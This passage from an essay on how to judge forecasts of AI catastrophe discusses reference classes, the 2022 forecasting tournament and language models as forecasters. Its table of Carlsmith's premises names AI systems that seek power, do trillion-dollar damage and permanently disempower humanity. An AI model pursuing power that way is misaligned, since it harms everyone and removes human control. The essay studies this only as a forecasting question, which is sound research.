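Combining the rows doesn't help either. The class of multi-step arguments by experts that a new technology will do unprecedented and final harm may have only one member with a credence of 10 percent, in which case the truth-ratio would be 0 or 1. If we use very broad classes instead, we treat careful and careless forecasts as equally reliable.

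### Ways of choosing the process

William Alston, whose theory of grounds Tang adapts, thought that psychology could identify the right type. Suppose the mechanism in Ida's mind responds to anything her biology teacher says about Darwin. Her teacher's low-pitched voice is then irrelevant, because a high-pitched one would produce the same response. Claims from her father don't count, because they would activate a different mechanism, which might give them a credence of only 60 percent.

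This works if each opinion comes from one definite mechanism, an assumption Alston did not fully defend. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, reports Conee and Feldman's objection that several sciences would classify the same mental event differently. For example, recognising a friend is an organic process, a visual process and a facial-recognition process.

It seems especially unlikely that a definite mechanism produces a credence in AI catastrophe. Carlsmith writes that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations came to mind. If one mechanism produced all those numbers, it is hard to say which of his other opinions it would assign 10 percent. *Epistemic Agency and the Generality Problem* (2017) suggests classifying a process by how the person forms their degree of confidence. In Carlsmith's case, we can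 at least see part of how he did that, since he multiplied several credences.

Another solution classifies an opinion by what it is based on. Comesaña (2006) argues in *A well-founded solution to the generality problem* that the relevant type is believing this particular proposition on this particular evidence. The choice isn't arbitrary, since most theories of justification already have to say what a belief is based on. But Wallbridge objects in *Solving the Current Generality Problem* that such types are too specific. Someone's evidence about AI may include every article they have read and conversation they have had, and nobody else will have the same evidence.

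Comesaña's solution also removes the other questions from the test. If the type is limited to credences in AI catastrophe, only the world can vary, as in Pettigrew's version of reliability. Tang rejects a similar restriction in Alston's work because it makes credences in unrepeatable events hard to justify.

Olsson looks for an answer in how people ordinarily classify things. Psychologists have found that people shown a kitchen chair tend to think of it as a chair, rather than as furniture or a kitchen chair. "Chair" is general enough to keep the number of categories small and specific enough to be informative. Olsson expects people to classify ways of forming beliefs at a middle level too, using "seeing" instead of "perceiving" or "seeing clearly".

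Olsson proposes an experiment in which two groups watch about twenty scenes of people forming beliefs. One group would judge whether each belief is justified, and the other whether the person formed it reliably. He credits the idea partly to Martin Jönsson, who suggested using film. Olsson predicts that people will largely agree within each group and that the two groups' answers will match. He reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that the people judging reliability will disagree with each other. When he wrote in 2011, he knew of nobody who had run the experiment.

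Agreement of this kind would be a good answer for ordinary perception, but it helps less with AI, because people disagree about how to classify the forecast. Those who worry about AI catastrophe tend to describe the 10 percent as an expert judgement, while those who don't may describe it as one more prophecy of doom. Even if everyone agreed on a class, it might be a poor guide to AI.

James Beebe proposed a statistical rule that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. We start with processes that solve the same kind of problem by the same procedure, and divide them further whenever a division changes the share of true answers. The right type is the broadest group that cannot be divided again in this way. In the invented table, if multi-step arguments about technology succeed more often when they concern the next five years, the rule separates them from the others.

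Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, prove that this rule either fails to give a definite answer or makes every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable. If a class contains both true and false propositions, some feature will separate them, and dividing by every such feature again leaves only truth-ratios of 0 and 1. We could allow only natural features, but Dutant and Olsson find serious problems with that as well.

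They also mention Mark Wunderlich's proposal to keep the reliability of every type instead of choosing one. For the invented forecast, the reliabilities would be 10.5, 4, 0 and 25 percent. Listing them all is more honest than selecting the most convenient row, but it doesn't settle whether 10 percent is a reliable credence.

### Hájek's wider problem

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that we can't avoid the reference class problem by speaking of probability instead of reliability. The problem is best known as an objection to the view that probabilities are frequencies, since the frequency of an event depends on the class we put it in. Hájek argues that it also arises for versions of the other main interpretations, including those that treat probability as a logical relation, a physical tendency or a person's degree of confidence. Some versions avoid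 it, but he calls them "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why probability should guide decisions.

Van Fraassen gives an example of how the problem can affect personal credences. Someone in Toronto is asked about the chance of precipitation, finds in an almanac that it falls on one day in five, and answers one in five. Asked next about snow, they look outside, see a cold, overcast December day, and say one in three. Both answers rest on sensible classes, but snow is a kind of precipitation, so it cannot be more probable than precipitation. A forecaster could make the same mistake by using one class for human extinction by AI and another for AI catastrophe.

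Hájek divides the problem in two. The first part is what the probability of an event really is, and he thinks this problem disappears once we recognise that every probability is conditional on something. In the table, the probability is 10.5 percent given that the forecast is an expert's and 4 percent given that it concerns unprecedented harm, and these figures do not conflict. The second part is which of these probabilities a person should use, and Hájek concedes that this problem remains.

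The usual advice is to use the narrowest reference class. Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, proves that this gives the most accurate credences when we know the frequencies and must give the same credence to cases we can't tell apart. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predicted disasters happen, and we can divide the 1,000 into two groups of 500, with 10 happening in the first group and 90 in the second. Giving 10 percent to every prediction yields an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Giving 2 percent to those in the first group and 18 percent to those in the second lowers the score to about 0.084.

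The difficulty comes when we know the frequency well for a broad class and hardly at all for a narrow one. Thorn shows that we can often estimate the narrow frequency from the broad one by treating the narrow class as one of the many subsets of the broad class. This is reasonable if we know nothing that sets the narrow class apart. In the case of AI, both sides think they know something that does. One side says that no earlier technology could make plans of its own, and the other says that predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong.

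### Whether AI catastrophe has a usable class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past events resemble AI catastrophe closely enough to give it a probability. They treat similarity to past events as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20 percent with the choice of past data, which is accurate enough for insurance. In 2015, Greece's possible exit from the euro was harder to classify, but one could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements. For AI catastrophe, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

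Narayanan and Kapoor consider two other ways to support a probability. One is a theory of how the event would happen. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause human extinction, but physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to estimate how large an impact would cause it. No comparable theory exists for technological progress and politics. The other is to trust forecasters who have done well on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that if someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe it, because the two subjects are too different.

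Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument that systematic overestimation of small risks is undetectable. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, another standard measure of accuracy, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

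An average score over all forecasts is a poor way to detect whether someone overestimates small probabilities. It is better to check the low credences separately. If someone gives 10 percent to each of 50 events that really have a probability of one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. A calibrated forecaster who gave 50 such forecasts would see that result only about 0.5 percent of the time. It is harder to find 50 propositions that are enough like AI catastrophe, so the argument about resemblance matters more than the argument about scoring.

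Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not limit people's freedom, and in particular should not restrict AI development, on the basis of estimates that reasonable people can reject. They think governments should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk of AI catastrophe is negligible. They do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, or to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise.

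One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI is likely to increase it. The reader added that good policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is a defensible political principle but no reason to think the risk is small.

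Another reader questioned what the number describes. An estimate of the risk from asteroids can assume that people do nothing about them, but AI has no such baseline, since companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product. A 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe therefore already includes a guess about future precautions, and a government can't use it to work out how much any new precaution would achieve.

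Supporters of forecasting point out that nuclear war has no clear reference class either, but governments still have to decide how much to spend preventing it. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, and a vaguer one than a number. These are good reasons to state a credence, but they do not make it reliable.

### An attempt to collect the classes

The economist Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, accepts that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses people at most tasks) has no precedent, but lists several classes of events to which it loosely belongs. Because these are classes of events rather than forecasts, we can use them to test the 10 percent figure but not the method that produced it. The table gives his estimates of the chance of extinction within fifty years.

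| Reference class | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Species that die out after a more capable species appears | 6.7% | 67% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.056% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Harmful incidents with existing AI systems | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 58.5% |

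The first row shows that the generality problem also arises within a single class. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans arrived, so the rate is 50 percent if the class is the arrival of humans. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average across great apes is 6.25 percent. Across the primates, of which there are about 450 species, the average is 0.11 percent.

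The estimate from earlier inventions depends on how many we list, because none of them has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption under which the estimated risk after n inventions without an extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). A list of 7 gives about 6 percent and a list of 81 gives about 0.6 percent.

Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes, with averages from about 0.03 to 4 percent. Much of this spread comes from the choice between two kinds of average. He also estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control, using classes such as the share that governments and companies control now. These estimates range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages of about 16 to 26 percent. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes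 permanent loss of control, to fall between his figures for extinction and for control of resources.

A 10 percent credence in AI catastrophe fits between those averages, but so would 5 or 15 percent. A share of resources is also not a probability of catastrophe, since people might still be safely in charge if AI controlled a fifth of the economy.

Critics say this method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that a collection shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. His figures support the second point. In the table, the only figures far above 10 percent come from what humans did to other animals and from the highest rate of defects in consumer products. The averages far below 1 percent come from treating AI like an asteroid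 or like past AI systems. The figures do not show which comparison is right, and Freitas-Groff presents them only as a starting point.

### Breaking the forecast into steps

If no other question closely resembles the whole question, some may still resemble its parts. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate has six premises, and his credence in each assumes that all the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works. The last column of the table lists the most similar questions whose answers we can check.

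| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Product so far | Checkable relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | Dated forecasts of what AI will be able to do |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Forecasts of which AI products people will buy |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | Safety faults found before and after a product's release |
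| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | The frequency and cost of past disasters |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | None that is close |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | None, since this is a judgement of value |

The first two premises have good comparison questions. Even Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters can show skill at predicting AI milestones, provided the questions are precise. The comparison questions for the third and fourth premises are weaker. Disasters costing over $1 trillion have happened, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, but none of them came from a machine that sought power. For the fifth premise, there is little beyond Freitas-Groff's comparison with other species.

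The steps that are easiest to check also affect the result least. The first two reduce the probability from 100 to 52 percent, roughly by half, and the other four reduce it from 52 to 5 percent, roughly by a factor of ten. If the first two premises were certain and the other credences stayed the same, the product would be 9.9 percent. A person could therefore reach a 10 percent credence by being right about AI progress and using Carlsmith's figures for the other four premises, which a good record on AI progress does little to support.

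Small errors also compound. Raising each of the first five credences by 10 points would bring the product to about 12 percent, and lowering each by the same amount would bring it to about 1.8 percent. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave results from about 1 to 40 percent.

The number of premises can also affect the answer. Many people hesitate to give any uncertain claim more than 90 percent. Someone with this habit can reach at most 53 percent with six premises, 35 percent with ten and 12 percent with twenty, however strong the argument is. Carlsmith recognises this problem and restates the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. Using fewer premises is also risky, because a single premise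 can hide several things that must all go wrong.

Carlsmith describes two further sources of error. One is that people may fail to imagine fully that the earlier premises are true. Suppose two events each have a probability of 50 percent, and the second always follows the first. The chance of both is 50 percent, but someone who forgets the connection will multiply and get 25 percent. In the AI argument, if AI has already done $1 trillion of damage, many safeguards have failed, and the credence in the next premise should reflect that.

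The catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if people built dangerous systems out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. The product leaves out such cases, so it is too low, and Carlsmith would add perhaps one or two percentage points for them.

Breaking the question into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree and lets us test part of the forecast. The generality problem remains, because we also don't know how reliable the process of multiplying six credences is. We could test that process by asking forecasters to break down other questions about technology in the same way, then comparing the resulting probabilities with what happened. We would still have to decide whether success on those questions carries over to the last three steps of an argument about AI.

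## The track records of people and systems that forecast AI catastrophe

The people and, lately, computer systems that assign probabilities to AI catastrophe have also forecast many other things, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The largest record of human forecasts about catastrophic risks comes from a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

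The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related dangers. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, joined teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says that few changed their minds, although the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

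Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these medians. The expert rows include only the 30 or so experts who specialised in AI.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
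| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups also disagreed about AI for reasons that had little to do with how soon advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

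Nobody could score the forecasts for 2050 and 2100 yet, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each participant predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest predictions earned the highest scores. High scorers gave lower estimates of catastrophe. Among AI experts, the median probability of mass deaths by 2100 was 12 percent overall but 3 percent in the top-scoring fifth, which had only five members.

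The superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring is weak evidence for the lower numbers. Reciprocal scoring measures how well forecasters predict other people's opinions, and people who share a mistake can predict one another very well. Hadshar reports that the advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had been talking to for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

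*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), by the tournament's organisers, reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. To explain the high estimates, the organisers suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. But someone who expects AI to seem fairly ordinary until it is capable enough to take control would make the same pattern of forecasts.

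The sample may also have biased the results. According to the full report, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The report also found that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually receptive to arguments about the end of the world.

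In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

### How the short-range questions turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate of these groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring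 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

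Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on three tests (of mathematics, general knowledge and reading) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
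| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each column were one person's credences, the superforecasters' average Brier score would be 0.82 and the experts' would be 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. But all four questions depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single test than to four independent ones.

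The experts may have done better on AI because they expect their own fields to move quickly, rather than because they have better judgement. On climate technology, where progress was slow, experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

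The Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero for every risk, including AI catastrophe. The results therefore don't show that either optimists or pessimists are better forecasters. A modest relationship would be hard to detect, however, because 38 questions measure each person's accuracy only roughly, and with 169 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance.

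A zero correlation means that accurate forecasters do not tend to give higher or lower probabilities of AI catastrophe than less accurate ones. Forecasting skill could still help in judging the risk. If it does, the most accurate quarter of participants would probably agree with each other more closely than the least accurate quarter. The published medians for each quarter cannot show whether this is so, because a median does not measure how closely a group's members agree.

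### The record on AI progress since then

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month or so. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe are recent, but some of its forecasts of AI progress have already failed. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists surveyed between 20 April and 11 May 2026 predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for it. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a new result put the figure at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

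Todd, a member of the panel, scored a wider collection of forecasts against 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd found that superforecasters and the public were the most mistaken, AI experts were somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events the company heads expected within six months generally took between six and 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI solved a famous open problem in September 2026, and Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

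Such errors affect forecasts of catastrophe because the panel's expert median for mass deaths from AI by 2100 was 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the two cases equally likely should give an overall probability of 6 percent. If they then decide that rapid progress is 90 percent likely, they should raise it to 9.2 percent. Correcting their view of AI progress alone cannot raise it above 10 percent, and the record of forecasts about AI progress does not show whether the 2 and 10 percent figures are right.

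The superforecasters seem to have learned from their misses. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their expectations of AI's effect on society rose about twice as much as the experts'. They now give a median date of 2047, three years earlier than the experts', for AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, if such AI arrives this century. The gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament may therefore be a poor guide to their current difference.

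The panel has also made forecasts that will be easier to check than those about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent. Both groups think that if it happens, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031.

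### Long horizons and small probabilities

Most superforecasters earned that title by forecasting questions that closed within two years, but an AI catastrophe could be decades away. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found few collections of old forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead, included probabilities and were precise enough to score. He concluded that they provide little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasting can be.

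Tetlock and three colleagues later published a rare study that met these conditions, *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023). They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster with time.

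This is mildly encouraging for experts, because it suggests that knowledge of a subject can stay useful for decades. However, Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. A specialist could do well by knowing which few countries had both a nuclear programme and a motive to build weapons. In AI, by contrast, the important quantities have changed faster than nearly all forecasters expected.

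Small probabilities are also hard to test because doing so takes many questions. Suppose we could find 50 independent questions like the tournament's question about mass deaths. If the experts' 12 percent were right for all of them, we would expect six of the events to happen, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 5 percent. If the superforecasters' 2.13 percent were right, that chance would be about 91 percent. Fifty such questions would therefore help a lot in settling the dispute, but they may be impossible to find. For extinction by 2030, the groups' medians were one in 5,000 and one in a million, so we would need many thousands of questions to expect even a few events at the higher rate.

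The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. When the Institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. Replying in a personal capacity to a reader of the announcement, an Institute employee guessed that the effect would be smaller for experts, who had mostly formed views beforehand, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The reader objected that a much smaller effect could still turn an estimate of 2 percent into 1 in 50,000.

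Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that standard forecasting contests are poorly suited to existential risk, because it takes too long to learn whether forecasts were accurate and it is hard to find short-term events that stand in for the long-term ones.

### Weighting experts by test questions

Engineers face a similar problem when they need expert opinion on a dam failure or volcanic eruption that has not happened yet. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), lets them give some experts more weight than others. Before answering the real question, each expert answers test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each unknown quantity, the expert states three values that the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling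 below, respectively.

These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should therefore find about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers in the four ranges. The model measures the distance from this ideal by

D = 2N × Σᵢ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability of range i and sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in it. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by luck. Unlike Dunn's calibration score, it is better when it is higher.

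Experts can score well on calibration alone by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model multiplies the calibration score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. It usually also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off. The example below uses invented experts and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert (invented) | True answers in each range | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight before scaling | Credence in a disaster |
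|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 4% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 0 | 40% |

The plain average of the three credences is 18.7 percent. The weighted average is 8.3 percent, because C was surprised far too often on the test questions and so gets no weight.

Researchers disagree about whether such weights improve forecasts. Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies in 2017 and found that weighting by performance beat equal weights in all but one. That comparison favors the model because they used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the result. When they set the weights with some of the questions and judged them with the rest, the advantage was smaller but remained in most of the studies. Robert Clemen had argued in 2008, from a smaller set of studies, that the model does not consistently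 beat a simple average under this fairer kind of test.

Even Colson and Cooke's favourable result is about using test questions from one field to predict performance on other questions in that field. It supports weighting AI experts by their performance on AI questions when forecasting something else about AI in the near future. To use the model for AI catastrophe, we would need test questions that draw on the same knowledge, and the tournament suggests that the ones we have do not help. Short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so weighting participants by accuracy would probably leave the average estimate about the same.

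### Language models as forecasters

A person can answer perhaps a few hundred forecasting questions a year, and changes over that year. A language model can answer thousands in a day with the same software and instructions, which makes it much easier to identify the process being tested. If a system gives 10 percent to 1,000 independent propositions, and that is the right probability for each, the share that turn out true will have a standard deviation of just under one percentage point. That is precise enough to distinguish forecasts of 10 percent that come true 10 percent of the time from ones that come true 15 percent of the time.

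ForecastBench, which the Institute runs, is one such test. It takes half of its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates the other half from databases of prices, conflicts and similar statistics. Epoch AI notes that models cannot have seen the answers during training, because they forecast events that have not happened yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, against 0.081 for superforecasters.

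In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not distinguish the accuracy of several AI systems from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The Institute considers these questions the better test of judgement because they often concern new, one-off events.

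Two objections weaken that result. First, the superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, which employs many of the superforecasters, likens this in *Not So Fast* to a race that one side left two years ago. Second, forecasters see the current market price when they answer market questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore match the best performers on these questions by copying the market.

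A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the first problem by using current human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he doubted in 2025 that language models could compete with skilled people, but changed his mind after they took five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest that August.

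A system can do well on these measures of accuracy and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. In Metaculus contests in 2025, rescaling the AI systems' probabilities with a simple fitted curve improved their average Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts, so the gain comes from calibration. It is as large as the penalty for being about 13 percentage points off on every forecast. Later systems are more accurate, but an error of that size is larger than a 10 percent forecast itself.

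The Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe dashboard shows forecasts from four general-purpose models. According to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short explanation. Their median forecast for a catastrophe by 2050 is 6 percent, and the individual forecasts in the launch data range from 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The highest forecast is five times the lowest, even though the models were trained on much the same text and search much the same web.

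The record from ForecastBench doesn't apply directly to these forecasts, because specialised systems achieved the parity result, while the catastrophe forecasts come from general models in a different set-up. The Institute also replaces the four models as better ones appear, so the process that produces next year's forecast will have little track record. A straightforward remedy for both problems would be to freeze one system, ask it thousands of ordinary questions alongside the catastrophe question, and publish how often its 10 percent forecasts come true. We would then know far more about that system than about any human forecaster, but we would still have to decide whether its record on ordinary questions applies to the catastrophe question.

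### Does skill carry over to AI catastrophe?

The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* argues that excellent calibration on elections and geopolitics "tells us nothing" about the same person's number for an unprecedented event. It accepts that a superforecaster's 17 percent is informative about a ceasefire, because the same person says 17 percent about hundreds of other things and roughly 17 percent of them happen. But superforecasters earn that calibration when questions close soon, similar events have happened before, and mistakes come to light in time to correct them. A forecast of AI catastrophe meets none of these conditions.

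Lack of feedback is the strongest reason to doubt the calibration of people who forecast AI catastrophe. Psychologists have long found that experts become well calibrated where they get quick and clear feedback, as in weather forecasting and bridge, and often stay overconfident where they don't. A weather forecaster soon finds out if events given a 10 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time, but someone who estimates the risk of AI catastrophe at twice its true level won't, and may have spent years among people who make the same mistake.

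A forecaster's record on other subjects is still some evidence about their AI forecasts. Suppose one person's 10 percent forecasts on politics, technology and disease have come true 10 percent of the time for years, and another's have come true 40 percent of the time. If both now say that AI catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, it would be odd to treat their numbers alike. The second person's record suggests that they tend to say 10 percent when the evidence warrants much more, and they may well do the same with AI. Some of the skills that make people accurate, such as noticing when two credences conflict, are also useful on any subject.

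The tournament provides evidence for this reply. Most of the superforecasters had qualified by forecasting politics and economics, but on questions about energy, weapons and AI they were about as accurate as specialists and far more accurate than the educated public. Their skill evidently carried over to unfamiliar subjects. It carried over least well to AI, where they gave an average probability of only 9.7 percent to what happened. Both the unfamiliar subject and the surprise matter, since they were forecasting a field that was new to them just as it stopped behaving as it had in the past.

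AI forecasters have the same weakness. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the methods that work elsewhere keep underestimating it. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one within months. Alexander also reports that AI systems the Institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. A forecast of AI catastrophe usually involves several such judgements, as in Carlsmith's six premises.

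A good general forecasting record is some reason to take a person's 10 percent seriously, but a weak reason to prefer it to another good forecaster's 1 percent. The tournament's results support both points. Its participants were more skilled forecasters than the public, but their skill did not predict whether they feared AI.

The tournament's next large group of questions, which closes in 2030, could strengthen the case for transfer. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If the people who were most accurate by 2025 are also the most accurate in 2030, including on the AI questions alone, their skill will have lasted eight years in a fast-changing field. The essay's argument will look much stronger if they stay the most accurate on every subject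 except AI.

A more direct test would be to choose forecasters only for their calibration on elections and wars, then have them identify many kinds of AI accident that have never happened and that they consider about 10 percent likely. If about a tenth of those accidents occurred, and less skilled forecasters did noticeably worse, that would be good evidence that calibration carries over to a new subject and to unprecedented events. Nobody has run such a test on enough questions.

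The Institute has begun a related experiment with Freeciv, a civilisation-building computer game. Researchers can save a game, ask a model what will happen, and then replay it from the same point many times. If the model gives a 10 percent chance that a certain civilisation collapses, they can count how often it does. Alexander says the game can be used to compare ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts, and to see how much accuracy falls from one kind to the next. It could also show whether a model calibrated on small events remains calibrated on the loss of everything, although the game's rules are fixed in advance and a model can learn them.

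## Judging a forecast by what happens in nearby possible situations

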